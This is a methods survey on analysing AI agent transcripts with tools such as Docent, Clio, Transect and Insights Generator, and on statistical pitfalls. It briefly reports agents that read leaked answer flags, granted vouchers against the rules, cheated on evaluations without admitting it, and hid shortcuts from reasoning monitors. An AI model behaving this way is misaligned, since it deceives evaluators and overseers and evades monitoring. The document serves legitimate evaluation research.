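Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. For these rules it was 0.355, which implies a chance agreement of about 25%. The study therefore uses the automatic labels to describe large groups of answers, but not to explain individual ones. That is reasonable only if the errors roughly cancel out, because rules that consistently label one type of failure as another will distort the totals too.

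Language models have similar trouble identifying causes. *MAESTRO* (2026) used three to judge why multi-agent systems had failed, and found that they could disagree about the specific cause even with identical inputs and definitions. The models saw only the system's final answer and the correct one, so part of the difficulty may be that the evidence for the cause was in the steps they did not see.

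### Searching with Docent

A scanner is worth validating if researchers plan to count something. For a first look, they may prefer to ask questions about the whole collection. Docent, which Meng and colleagues built at the research organisation Transluce, lets them type a question such as "did the agent do anything irrelevant to the task?" A language model then reads every transcript and describes each match. Docent can also group the matches, using a large model to propose the groups and a smaller one to assign each description. Users can test a suspected cause by counterfactual replay.

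The most detailed example concerns InterCode, a set of security puzzles for beginners. GPT-4o had succeeded in 68.6% of runs on 79 tasks, with five runs per task. Meng and colleagues used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, and noticed that many runs involved missing tools. They then used Docent to identify the tools the agent had tried to use, installed them and turned on internet access. The success rate rose to 78% with the same model.

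GPT-4o still failed all five attempts on 11 tasks. The team read these transcripts themselves and found that four of the tasks were broken. One asked who owned an internet address, but the owner had changed since the answer key was written. GPT-4o solved five of the other seven with the team's help. On one of these, it had found a file called "hidden" but didn't look inside until the team pointed it out.

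Those five tasks shouldn't count toward GPT-4o's score, because the people giving the hints knew or had looked up what would help. In one task, they directly corrected the agent's code. But the results show how close the agent had come to solving the tasks, which its scores of zero don't show.

Docent also turned up problems in three other benchmarks:

- **Cybench.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 25% of runs. A search for unintended shortcuts found a task where it had read the flag in a setup file that the agent should not have been able to see. When the team removed the flag from the file's contents, the agent failed ten times out of ten. One task out of 40 can account for at most 2.5 percentage points of the score.
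- **τ-bench.** Here agents serve airline customers. Claude twice gave a customer a $100 voucher when the rules did not allow it, once as a gesture of sympathy after the death of the customer's wife.
- **AgentHarm.** This benchmark measures whether agents help with harmful requests. A tool returned an error message that contained the folder name "harmful_tools", and the agent then refused to plagiarise a short story. When the team shortened the name to "tools", Claude agreed to do it.

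The AgentHarm case matters for safety because the error message made the agent look more cautious than it otherwise was. This is a single example, so researchers would need to replay it several times with each folder name to measure the effect.

The question about irrelevant behaviour turned up ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck on an InterCode task and began to write gibberish, including a mention of "chestnut facts". Nobody would have built a scanner for that in advance. A vague question was enough to find it, but someone still had to think of asking whether the agent ever lost track of its task.

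Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, so users have to open the transcripts behind them. Later versions emphasize checking more, and Transluce now describes a process in which experts label examples and users refine an automatic judge against those labels.

A more recent Docent analysis, summarised on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, traced GPT-5.1 Codex's lower score on Terminal-Bench to time-outs. With the same scaffold, the model scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex and timed out more often (49% against 29%). From the scores alone, an engineer might have concluded that the newer model was worse at the tasks, when it may just have been slower.

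### Clustering

A search needs a question. *Clustering* instead groups similar texts together and leaves the analyst to work out what each group has in common. Anthropic uses it to study conversations between people and its model Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system, which works in five steps:

1. A language model answers a short question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done.
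2. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into groups.
4. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

The k-means algorithm starts with several provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose five texts have the one-number embeddings 1, 2, 3, 9 and 11, and the centres start at 1 and 2. The first centre gets only the text at 1. The other four texts average 6.25, so the second centre moves there. Now 2 and 3 are closer to the first centre and switch groups. The centres move to 2 and 10, and the groups {1, 2, 3} and {9,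 11} no longer change.

The algorithm always returns as many groups as the analyst requested, whether or not the texts fall into groups. The groups also depend on the question asked in the first step. Conversations about Python, tax and poetry might form three groups if the question is about topic, and three different groups if it is about how frustrated the user was.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated from a known list of topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to classify, because people change the subject and don't write their messages to fit a category. Running Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

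Clustering can show patterns that can't be seen in any single transcript. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but together they led investigators to a network of automated accounts producing spam.

Anthropic also used the groups to check its existing safety classifiers. For each group, the team compared how often the classifiers flagged conversations with how worrying another model rated them. The classifiers flagged many conversations about the fighting abilities of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but only 60% of those in a group devoted to extremely violent and sexual novels. An analyst could check a scanner for agent transcripts in the same way, to find where its mistakes are concentrated.

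Clustering is a poor way to find rare events. If five of 100,000 conversations involve a dangerous request, k-means will probably put them in larger groups with conversations on similar topics. To protect privacy, Clio's ordinary analyses also discard groups that come from too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

### Open coding

Analysts can also create the categories themselves by *open coding*, a method from the social sciences. They read transcripts without a fixed list of categories and attach a short label to anything that seems important. Then they compare the labels, merge those that describe the same thing, and write definitions that other people can apply.

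An analyst might label the transcript about the crash on an empty date "edits unopened file" and "reports crash fixed, tests fail", and label another transcript "says email sent, no email". The analyst could then merge the last two labels into "claims success without evidence" and look for other examples.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used open coding on 150 transcripts to build MAST, a classification of 14 types of failure in systems where several language-model agents work together. After three rounds of labelling and redefining the categories, the raters' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model that applied the finished definitions reached 0.77.

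The 14 types fall into three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and the checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of the last two from agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents working in sequence reached a confident estimate because the later ones did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

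A kappa of 0.88 shows that people who had worked through the definitions applied them very consistently, but not that another team would have derived the same 14 types from the same transcripts. The choice of transcripts also affects which types are found. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) develops a separate classification from runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds and got it wrong. This is a sensible way to collect examples of failure, but the same communication problems may be just as common in runs that succeeded.

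Open coding takes too long for thousands of transcripts, so researchers often have a language model apply the finished categories. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), each researcher read 100 chatbot conversations, and a model then labelled 10,000. The researchers argue that the labels are reliable because the labelling model was much more capable than the chatbots. That advantage disappears when researchers study the newest models. A language model also influenced the categories themselves, because its provisional labels had guided the researchers' reading.

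Language models can take over the first stage too, by proposing patterns from a sample of transcripts for researchers to check on the rest.

### Following one long run

When a single run contains millions of tokens, an analyst needs an overview of it. Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues released in October 2026, puts the run on a timeline with one position for each output of the main agent. Some layers of the timeline show events taken directly from the record, such as messages from people and the launch of sub-agents, and others show labels from language models. Every point links back to the transcript.

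Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to do a machine-learning research project and write a paper. The agent launched 79 sub-agents, and a human operator sent 57 messages, mostly to sort out permissions and tools. A language model classified each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, as one of ten research activities or as "other".

Only two outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 for "reflecting" and 27 for "evidence interpretation". The pattern looked similar under a separate set of labels, where reviewing and writing the paper took about 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens counted, and coming up with a solution took about 22,000.

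The agent may have looked for new ideas more often than the few instances in the timeline suggest, because each output could have only one label. If the agent had an idea in the middle of a long debugging session, the label would probably be "debugging", and the idea would not appear in the timeline. Researchers could test this by asking experts to read a random sample of outputs and mark every activity in each one.

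The same model labelled each of the 580 outputs five times, using the same definitions. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs (81.7%), so most labels were stable. However, the model can make the same mistake five times, so Pilditch and colleagues treat agreement as evidence that a label is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

### Categories that change

Analysts often don't know exactly what a category should include until they have seen difficult cases. While reviewing their validation results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models gave up on a puzzle and declared it unsolvable, or blamed the computer environment. They widened the "indirect refusal" category to include these responses.

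Such a change can reverse a comparison if the analyst doesn't relabel the older transcripts. Suppose model A openly refuses in 50 of 1,000 runs and gives up in another 60, while model B refuses in 40 and gives up in 50. If the analyst labels A's runs before widening the refusal category to include giving up, and B's runs afterwards, A's refusal rate is 5% and B's is 9%, so B looks worse. Under the wider definition, A's rate is 11%, which is higher than B's.

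The revised scanner also needs a new validation set. Dubois and colleagues compared it with the labels they already had. They had revised it in response to a review of its results on those labels, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a good score on new transcripts would be.

It is also debatable whether giving up is a refusal. Four of InterCode's tasks were broken, and an agent that correctly said so would count as refusing under the new definition. Researchers who want to know whether a model is unwilling to help should probably separate agents that give up on a solvable task from those that report a real fault.

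Existing classifications have the same problem. In one of the probability-estimation cases, several agents drifted to a midpoint while trying to agree, and no single MAST category fitted well. An analyst could put the case in the closest category, call it "other" or create a new category, and each choice would change the counts. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving scanners an "other" option with an explanation, which can reveal cases the definitions don't cover.

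Transect requires a fixed set of categories for each family of evaluations and stores the definitions with the results. It can also test whether the labels change when the categories are renamed but their definitions stay the same. This makes analysts' choices visible but doesn't remove the need to make them. Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts have a great deal of freedom in choosing the model, definitions and unit of analysis, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same transcript.

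### What transcripts leave out

Even perfect labels cover only what the transcript contains. Some gaps are technical, and developers can fix many of these by recording more. In the research run, Pilditch and colleagues found 922 cases where one agent or task read a file that another had written. They could not determine the purpose of 558 of them, partly because the logs did not record the contents of every exchange. Transect labels sub-agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may not be what they did.

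A model's written reasoning is a harder case because the model may leave out what matters, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests for cheating. When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. As training went on, the model mentioned shortcuts less, but its solutions showed more signs of them. Google did not see the same decline in mentions in a comparable run without that pressure.

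A scanner that searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have shown them becoming less common when they were becoming more common. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts early in training and mentions 90 of them, then later takes 130 and mentions 80. The scanner would count 90 and then 80, although the actual number of shortcuts rose by 30%.

The problem seems to be growing. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, including how much a model's reasoning reveals about what it is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

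Analysts who scan the agent's actions and their results can rely less on its reasoning. Google could still detect the unmentioned shortcuts because they left signs in the solutions. But this works only if the analyst knows what a shortcut looks like in a finished solution, and a new kind of shortcut may look like ordinary good work.

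## Proposing patterns from a sample and checking them across all runs

Scanners and dependency detection both rely on categories that somebody has already defined. Several newer systems have a language model propose the patterns instead. They search in two stages:

1. A language model reads a sample of the runs and proposes patterns in words.
2. Each proposal becomes a question about a single run, such as "does the agent edit a file it has not opened?" A language model or ordinary code answers the question for every run, and the analyst compares the answers between cohorts.

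Suppose an agent failed in 100 of 250 runs. A model reads 40 of the transcripts and proposes two patterns, and the second stage produces these invented counts:

| Proposed pattern | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file it has not opened | 45 of 100 (45%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Apologises to the user | 30 of 100 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

The unopened files are worth investigating. The apologies are equally common in both groups, and the model probably flagged them only because the few failed runs it read happened to contain several.

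### D5 and VibeCheck

The design comes from research on text in general. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built D5, which describes how two collections of text differ. The user supplies the collections and a goal, such as finding out what passengers complain about. GPT-3 reads batches of texts from both collections until it has proposed 60 differences. A smaller model then judges whether each description fits each text, and the score is

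V = share of collection A that fits − share of collection B that fits

If 30% of one airline's reviews mention a lack of legroom and 14% of another's do, V is 0.16.

On artificial collections that differed in a known way, a random proposal from GPT-4 was right 8% of the time, while the proposal that scored highest in the second stage was right 27% of the time.

D5 produced 3,296 differences between real collections of text. The researchers picked 21 by hand and paid people to judge them on texts that D5 had not used. Thirteen remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many patterns at once. In all 13, people's judgments showed a smaller difference than the model's, averaging about 0.12 instead of 0.29. The model may have judged too generously, and it also scored the patterns on the same half of the data used to propose them, which tends to inflate the scores.

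*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to compare language models. In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes traits on which the two models differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each of many other pairs has more of the trait. VibeCheck drops traits on which these judges disagree too often, and looks for new ones in the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart.

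When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the traits they found were 80% accurate at predicting which model had written an answer. A fixed list of ten common traits was 72% accurate. Both were about 60% accurate at predicting which answer users preferred, so finding a real difference between models does not mean that users care about it.

VibeCheck also rediscovered most of the differences that 200 human annotators had listed between ChatGPT's answers and people's. One it missed was that ChatGPT makes up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o missed this because it has the same weakness. This is a serious limitation of using one language model to find another's mistakes.

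### How Insights Generator works

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, apply the two stages to agent transcripts. Their system, which they built at Scale AI and published in May 2026, divides the work among three kinds of agent:

- **Scouts** look for patterns. Each one typically samples 50 to 200 transcripts and returns a list of hypotheses, with quotations and a rough estimate of how common each pattern is.
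- **Investigators** test one hypothesis each on the whole collection, or on a large part of it. They label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
- The **orchestrator** receives the user's question, sends out the other agents, decides whether another round is worthwhile, and writes the report from the confirmed findings.

Scouts also look for steps that an agent left out. A text search can't find a missing step directly, so a Scout predicts what an agent that took the step would have written, searches for that text, and examines the runs that lack it.

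The transcripts are too long for any model to read all at once, so Insights Generator stores them in a table with one row per run. Its agents analyse the table by writing Python code. To test the pattern about unopened files, an Investigator would call a function that has Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, read each transcript separately and answer yes or no. The code would save the answers as a new column and calculate the failure rate for each answer. Only those rates would enter the Investigator's context, not the 250 transcripts.

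Other agents can reuse the column, and each new agent starts with a summary of all the columns, including their missing values and notable correlations. An agent can still open individual transcripts.

After the small model has filled in the column, the remaining analysis is ordinary counting. An analyst could run a G-test on the counts, as Howe did for the Phoenix events.

### Wrong models that run without errors

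Manglik and colleagues' example comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions. GPT-5.4 attempted 250 of these questions with web search and Python, and answered 59 correctly. Insights Generator reported that in 94 of the 112 failed runs that used Python (84%), the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. GPT-5.4 cross-checked its results in 19 runs but did not detect the mistake in any of them.

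In an invented example, a question is about drawing cards without replacement, but the agent's code puts each card back. The agent checks the result by rerunning the simulation with different random numbers and gets nearly the same wrong answer. This check can reveal an arithmetic slip, but not a misreading of the question.

Counting Python error messages would miss all of these runs, so the finding shows what the method can add. The 84% figure is less certain because Manglik and colleagues could confirm the 112 from recorded data, but the 94 depend on a language model's judgement. Recognising that a calculation uses the wrong model requires knowing the right one, and a strong language model had just failed these questions.

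The pattern is also partly true by definition, because when an agent relies on code that runs and the answer is wrong, the code has usually calculated the wrong thing. The claim that cross-checking does not help is more useful, but it rests on only 19 runs. If checks caught one mistake in ten, there would still be about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of seeing no catches in 19 runs. And if all 19 were failed runs, as the wording suggests, the count leaves out any run where a check caught the mistake and the agent then answered correctly.

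An engineer could test the claim by replaying the runs with an instruction to solve the problem in a second, independent way before answering.

### Whether the reports help

In their main test, Manglik and colleagues asked professional software engineers to improve an agent's scaffold using a report. Half received a report from Insights Generator, and the others received one from CC Subagents, a version of the coding agent Claude Code that also uses scouts and investigators but has no shared table. The engineers did not know which system had produced their report.

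The agents worked on SpreadsheetBench, which consists of spreadsheet tasks, or APEX-Agents, which consists of long tasks in law, banking and consulting. These are the average scores on tasks that the engineers had not seen:

| Benchmark | Engineers per report | Original scaffold | With CC Subagents report | With Insights Generator report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 6 | 27.0% | 43.2% (+16.2) | 57.4% (+30.4) |
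| APEX-Agents | 8 | 19.44% | 18.40% (−1.04) | 20.49% (+1.05) |

On SpreadsheetBench, the two groups differ by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 24.8. On APEX-Agents, they differ by three tasks out of 144, with a p-value of 0.053.

No group worked without a report, so it is unclear how much of the 30.4 points the report contributed. Engineers with a coding assistant would surely have made some improvements without one. Everyone in a group also used the same report, so the experiment compared only two reports, and another report from either system might have been better or worse.

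A second experiment did include conditions without a report. Here a coding agent revised the scaffold over several rounds. In most conditions it received a fresh report each time, and the researchers used a separate set of validation tasks to choose the best round. These are the scores of the chosen rounds on the test tasks:

| What the coding agent received | SpreadsheetBench, trial 1 | SpreadsheetBench, trial 2 | APEX-Agents (of 144) |
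|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator report | 80% | 87.9% | 28 |
| CC Subagents report | 76% | 81.8% | 23 |
| Transcripts without a report | not run | 82.8% | 39 |
| Only the scaffold's code | 80% | 75.8% | 35 |

The original scaffold scored 41% to 44% on SpreadsheetBench, and the coding agent nearly doubled that score without any report. Insights Generator came first in one trial and tied for first in the other.

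On APEX-Agents, the original scaffold solved 30.8 tasks on average. Manglik and colleagues emphasise a score of 42 for Insights Generator, the highest of any condition, but that was the best test score from seven rounds. In the round selected using the validation tasks, the test score was only 28. Neither 42 nor 28 is reliable, because validation scores were a poor guide to test scores on this benchmark and each condition had only one trial. The coding agent did well when it read the transcripts itself, and there is no clear evidence that the reports helped more.

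One failure does show why it helps to look at the runs. In the first SpreadsheetBench trial, the agent that saw only the code added an instruction to guess a value instead of leaving a cell empty. The score fell from 80% to 58%, and 12 of the 13 new failures came from filling cells that were supposed to be empty.

### Language models as judges

Manglik and colleagues also had language models compare pairs of reports and choose the one an engineer would find more useful. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, Insights Generator won 76.0% of its comparisons on SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and CC Subagents won 60.7%. On APEX-Agents, they won 88.9% and 77.8%, respectively. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the systems ranked in nearly the same order on the first two benchmarks and in a broadly similar order on APEX-Agents.

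Two judges can agree and still reward the wrong things. Manglik and colleagues provide several reasons to suspect this:

- They had a model check findings against the cited transcripts and removed those it considered unsupported. The judges preferred the original, unfiltered reports in 13 of 16 comparisons.
- When they removed the function that labels each transcript, the reports scored higher for quality (1.68 against 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 3), although 18.2% of the findings cited runs that did not exist. With this version, the coding agent's best round on APEX-Agents solved 19 tasks instead of 34. (The judges scored reports that had a larger budget than those the coding agent used.)
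- Reports that Insights Generator produced with the open model GLM-5.3 Flash won every comparison against those it produced with Opus 4.6, but were no better for improving scaffolds.

Twelve human experts rated 23 individual findings without knowing which system had produced each one. The average ratings were nearly equal, at 4.25 out of 5 for Insights Generator and 4.22 for CC Subagents. CC Subagents scored slightly higher on correctness, but the experts agreed with one another too little for small differences to be meaningful.

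Optimising a system for a language-model judge's approval can make its hypotheses less accurate. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) examined predictions about changes to neural networks whose effects were already recorded. On a common type of prediction, a system optimised this way was right 49% of the time with a Claude Sonnet model, compared with 65% for the alternative. With Claude Opus the figures were 52% and 89%, but with a GPT model they were close, at 62% and 66%.

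#### A reference set without an answer key

Another weakness of the quality scores is that they rely on the systems' own findings. Nobody knows all the real patterns in a collection of transcripts, so Manglik and colleagues pooled the findings of all the systems and had a model group them into distinct observations, 50 each for SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam. The judge then scored how well each report explained each observation. These observations leave out any pattern that every system missed and may include mistakes that several systems made.

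The set does not obviously favour Insights Generator, which contributed to only 12 of the 50 observations on SpreadsheetBench. Researchers can't use the set to measure how much the systems overlooked, but they could plant known faults in a scaffold and count how many each system finds.

#### Which parts matter

The judges clearly preferred reports from the full system with Scouts and Investigators, which won 76.0% of its comparisons. An orchestrator with general-purpose helpers won 65.6%, and an orchestrator alone won 29.9%. In the coding-agent experiment on APEX-Agents, with a limit of $50 per report, the best rounds of these three versions solved 34, 31 and 32 tasks respectively. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the original scaffold's score varied by about 2.6 tasks between trials.

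It is also unclear whether the second stage improved the scaffolds. With spending limits of $10 and $25, the money ran out before any Investigator started, so the reports contained only unchecked findings. The coding agent's best rounds still solved 33 and 34 tasks.

### Checking a pattern on the runs that suggested it

When Investigators do run, they test each pattern partly on the data that suggested it. In the published algorithm, Scouts receive a sample of the collection and Investigators receive the whole collection, including that sample. The three collections contained 236 to 296 runs, so a Scout that reads 200 has seen most of them. Even if eight Scouts each read only 50 of 236 runs at random, together they would read about 85% of the collection.

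This can make a chance pattern look real. Suppose a Scout reads 200 of 300 runs and notices that the agent fails more often when it starts by listing the files. In fact there is no relation:

| Runs | Failed after listing files | Failed without listing files |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 that the Scout read | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| The other 100 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All 300 | 85 of 150 (57%) | 65 of 150 (43%) |

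A difference as large as the one in the first row arises by chance for about one in 200 irrelevant patterns, and a Scout may consider many patterns. The Investigator would see only the last row, where the p-value is about 0.02, and would probably confirm the pattern even though the 100 new runs show no difference.

The check is still useful for correcting a Scout's estimate of how common a behaviour is, especially if the Scout read only a small part of the collection. But it provides only weak evidence that a difference between failed and successful runs will reappear in new runs.

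The simplest solution is to check patterns on different runs from those used to propose them, as Zhong and colleagues did when people judged D5's findings. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic version for comparing two models. One model describes possible differences between the two, and another tries to tell from each description which of the two wrote answers that were not used in the search. Most descriptions worked only moderately less well on other kinds of prompts than on the kinds they were based on.

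But if Manglik and colleagues had split their collection in half, each half would have had only about ten cross-checking runs. Insights Generator could instead record which runs each Scout has read and report the results for the remaining runs separately.

### Searching for several explanations

Language models tend to propose the same strong pattern repeatedly in different words. D5, for example, listed both "rude and unprofessional" staff and "rude and unhelpful" staff as separate complaints. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents HypAgent, which deals with this problem in tables of data. The user supplies a table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and HypAgent repeats these steps:

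1. It fits a model to the outcome using the hypotheses it has accepted so far, and keeps the residual.
2. A language model proposes six variables or directions that might explain the residual. Code scores each one on 1,000 rows and selects the best.
3. The language model refines that candidate on the full table, looking for thresholds, special conditions and other variables that might account for the relation.
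4. HypAgent accepts the hypothesis if an effect of more than two percentage points remains after adjustment for related variables.

The search stops when none of the six candidates explains at least 2% of the remaining variation. The search is essentially Tukey's procedure of describing the data and then looking for structure in what is left, with a language model choosing where to look.

The score in the second step is

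s = variance of the group averages / total variance

In the invented Phoenix example, replanning helps a fast fireboss but harms a slow one. Replanning scores zero because the average success rate is 55% with or without it. The average success rates for the two thinking speeds are 70% and 40%, so thinking speed scores 0.15² / (0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.09, which is enough to pass. HypAgent could therefore discover this interaction, but only by starting from thinking speed.

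To test HypAgent, the researchers created 15 artificial tables with 351 planted effects. Because they controlled how the data was generated, they could change a variable and see whether the outcome changed as a hypothesis predicted.

| Method | Correct proposals | Planted effects found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 47% | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude Code | 31% | 39% | 0.35 |
| Search for subgroups | 6% | 5% | 0.05 |
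| Ranking by correlation | 0% | 1% | 0.00 |

More than half of HypAgent's hypotheses were wrong. The tables had at least a million rows, so few of these errors are likely to be due to chance. HypAgent often found a relevant variable but described the effect incorrectly, as it did for 119 of the 172 planted effects it missed.

The scores for the simple methods are less informative. To count as correct, a hypothesis had to give the right conditions and an effect size within 10% of the true one. Ranking by correlation can produce only hypotheses that an outcome rises or falls with a variable, and only 30 of the 351 planted effects had a comparably simple form.

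Removing any of the main steps made HypAgent worse. Without the residual, it produced 68.8% more duplicates, and without refinement its F1 fell by 0.34. The tests did not include data from AI programs, where an analyst may have hundreds of runs instead of millions.

### Comparison with simple counting

Manglik and colleagues compared Insights Generator with four statistical baselines. One ranked tool calls, error messages and short phrases by how much more often they appeared in failed runs. Another tested 40 to 60 hand-made features of each run and looked for groups with many failures. In the other two, a language model wrote a report, in one case from the statistical results and in the other from 20 transcripts that those results helped select. The baselines won none of their 48 comparisons with Insights Generator.

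The judges wanted explanations and suggested repairs, which a list of counts does not contain. Nobody gave the baseline reports to engineers or to the coding agent, so it is unknown whether they would have led to worse scaffolds. The baseline reports cost no more than $0.28 each, while an Insights Generator report cost about $44 on average for SpreadsheetBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and $174 for APEX-Agents.

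When the data are already in columns, counting can do as well as a language model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) compared relationships that a language model proposed in medical data with those from a plain statistical scan, and tested both on held-out data:

| Source | All proposals that held | Proposals that held after passing a check on the training data |
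|---|---|---|
| Language model | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Statistical scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |

Random pairs of variables held 6% of the time, so the language model's unchecked proposals were not much better than guesses. After the check, the language model and the scan were about equally reliable and mostly found the same relationships. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of the language model's passed the check and held, and 16 of those were also among the scan's 22.

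Counting can also work on columns created by a machine. Jiang and colleagues measured how often proposed differences between models were real, counting a difference as real if a judge found a gap of more than one percentage point. Differences proposed from counts of sparse-autoencoder features were real more often than those proposed by language models when several models were compared, and about equally often when only two were.

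Language models have the clearest advantage when a pattern depends on meaning. Zhong and colleagues compared D5 with Naive Bayes, which picks out the words that best distinguish two collections of text. Naive Bayes worked well when single words showed the difference. But it couldn't describe biblical style as D5 could, because that style depends largely on sentence structure. When the task was to compare the topics of English and German texts, Naive Bayes returned common words such as "the" and "die", because language distinguished the texts better than topic did.

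Using a language model makes the analysis less reproducible. A program that counts timeouts gives the same answer every time, but Dunlap and colleagues warn that running VibeCheck again can produce different traits and different results. The labels can also be wrong in ways that more runs will not fix. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30% of both failed and successful runs. If the model is told which runs failed, and it wrongly reports the behaviour in a fifth of the failed runs that lack it but labels all other runs correctly, the rate among failed runs appears to be 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 44%. Labelling every run would only make this false difference look more certain.

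An analyst can reduce the problem by hiding the score from the labelling model, but a transcript that ends with a failed test reveals the outcome anyway. It is safer to validate the labels separately on failed and successful runs and compare the error rates.

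## False patterns, and when a pattern counts as a finding

Even with perfect labels, a search that tests enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. Suppose a version of Phoenix has 10 types of failure and 6 recovery actions. Dependency detection would then test 760 patterns across its three forms (100 + 60 + 600). If no event influenced what came after it, each test would still have about a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so about 38 patterns would pass.

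A real program also contains some real patterns. Suppose there are 30, and the test detects 80% of them:

| | Patterns tested | Patterns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 30 | 24 |
| Not real | 730 | about 37 |
| Total | 760 | about 61 |

About 60% of the patterns on the resulting list would be false, although every one of them has a p-value below 0.05.

False patterns also tend to occur in groups, because overlapping patterns are usually significant together, as Howe (1996) found in the Phoenix traces. An analyst could easily mistake the patterns in such a group for independent confirmation of one another.

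### The best of many candidates

Cohen later studied the same problem in programs that learn rules from data. Such a program typically scores many candidate rules, picks the one with the highest score, and then checks whether that score is good enough. *Overfitting Explained* (1997) shows that this check is flawed because it compares the winner's score with the scores a single candidate would get by chance, when it should use the scores the best of many candidates would get by chance. For example, one die shows a six 17% of the time, but the highest of five dice is a six 60% of the time.

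Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace three known faults of learning programs to this mistake: choosing the wrong variables, fitting models to noise, and sometimes doing worse after searching more. The paper discusses three remedies, which also apply to run data.

The *Bonferroni adjustment* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 760 patterns, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.00007, and the G needed for significance rises from 3.84 to about 15.9. The Phoenix dependency, with a G of 38.6, would still pass easily, but the invented one with a rare precursor and a G of 5.1 would not.

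*Randomization testing* measures how high G can get by chance in a search. The analyst shuffles the target failures among the precursors, which destroys any real relation, then repeats the whole search and notes the highest G. After 1,000 shuffles, the analyst keeps only the patterns in the real data whose G exceeds 95% of these highest values. This takes more computing than a Bonferroni adjustment but is usually less strict, because it accounts for the overlap between patterns.

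*Cross-validation* divides the data into several parts. The program searches all the parts but one and scores the best pattern it finds on the part it left out. It repeats this until it has left out each part once.

### Choices that nobody counts

An analyst who runs only one test can have the same problem if they would have run a different test had the data looked different. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) say they think this happens more often in practice than trying many tests and reporting the best. Such analysts can honestly say that they did not go looking for a significant result, but their p-values are still too low.

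One example is a study of men's arm circumference and political attitudes. The researchers expected arm size to matter more among richer men. For the American students, this result was not significant on the questionnaire scale from the Danish part of the study. It became significant after the researchers removed two questions that worked poorly in the United States. Removing unreliable questions is sensible, but the researchers might have kept them if the first result had been significant.

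An engineer who studies search timeouts has similar choices. Suppose the engineer sees in the data that timeouts seem more harmful on long tasks, and tests only those. That is easy to justify, because long tasks involve more searching. If timeouts had seemed more harmful on short tasks, the engineer could have tested those instead, on the grounds that short tasks leave less time to recover. The engineer runs only one test either way, but if timeouts have no effect, the chance of a significant result is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, not 5%.

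The engineer may also decide whether to exclude runs that reached the time limit, count a partial score as a failure, or include runs with an older model. Together with the choice of tasks, these choices give 2⁴ = 16 possible analyses. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one is significant would be 56%. The analyses overlap, so the real chance is lower, but the engineer can't calculate it from the one test they ran.

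Gelman and Loken consider it normal for good scientists to refine a hypothesis after seeing the data, but they object to taking the resulting p-value at face value. They also note that the problem is much smaller when effects are large and measurements are precise.

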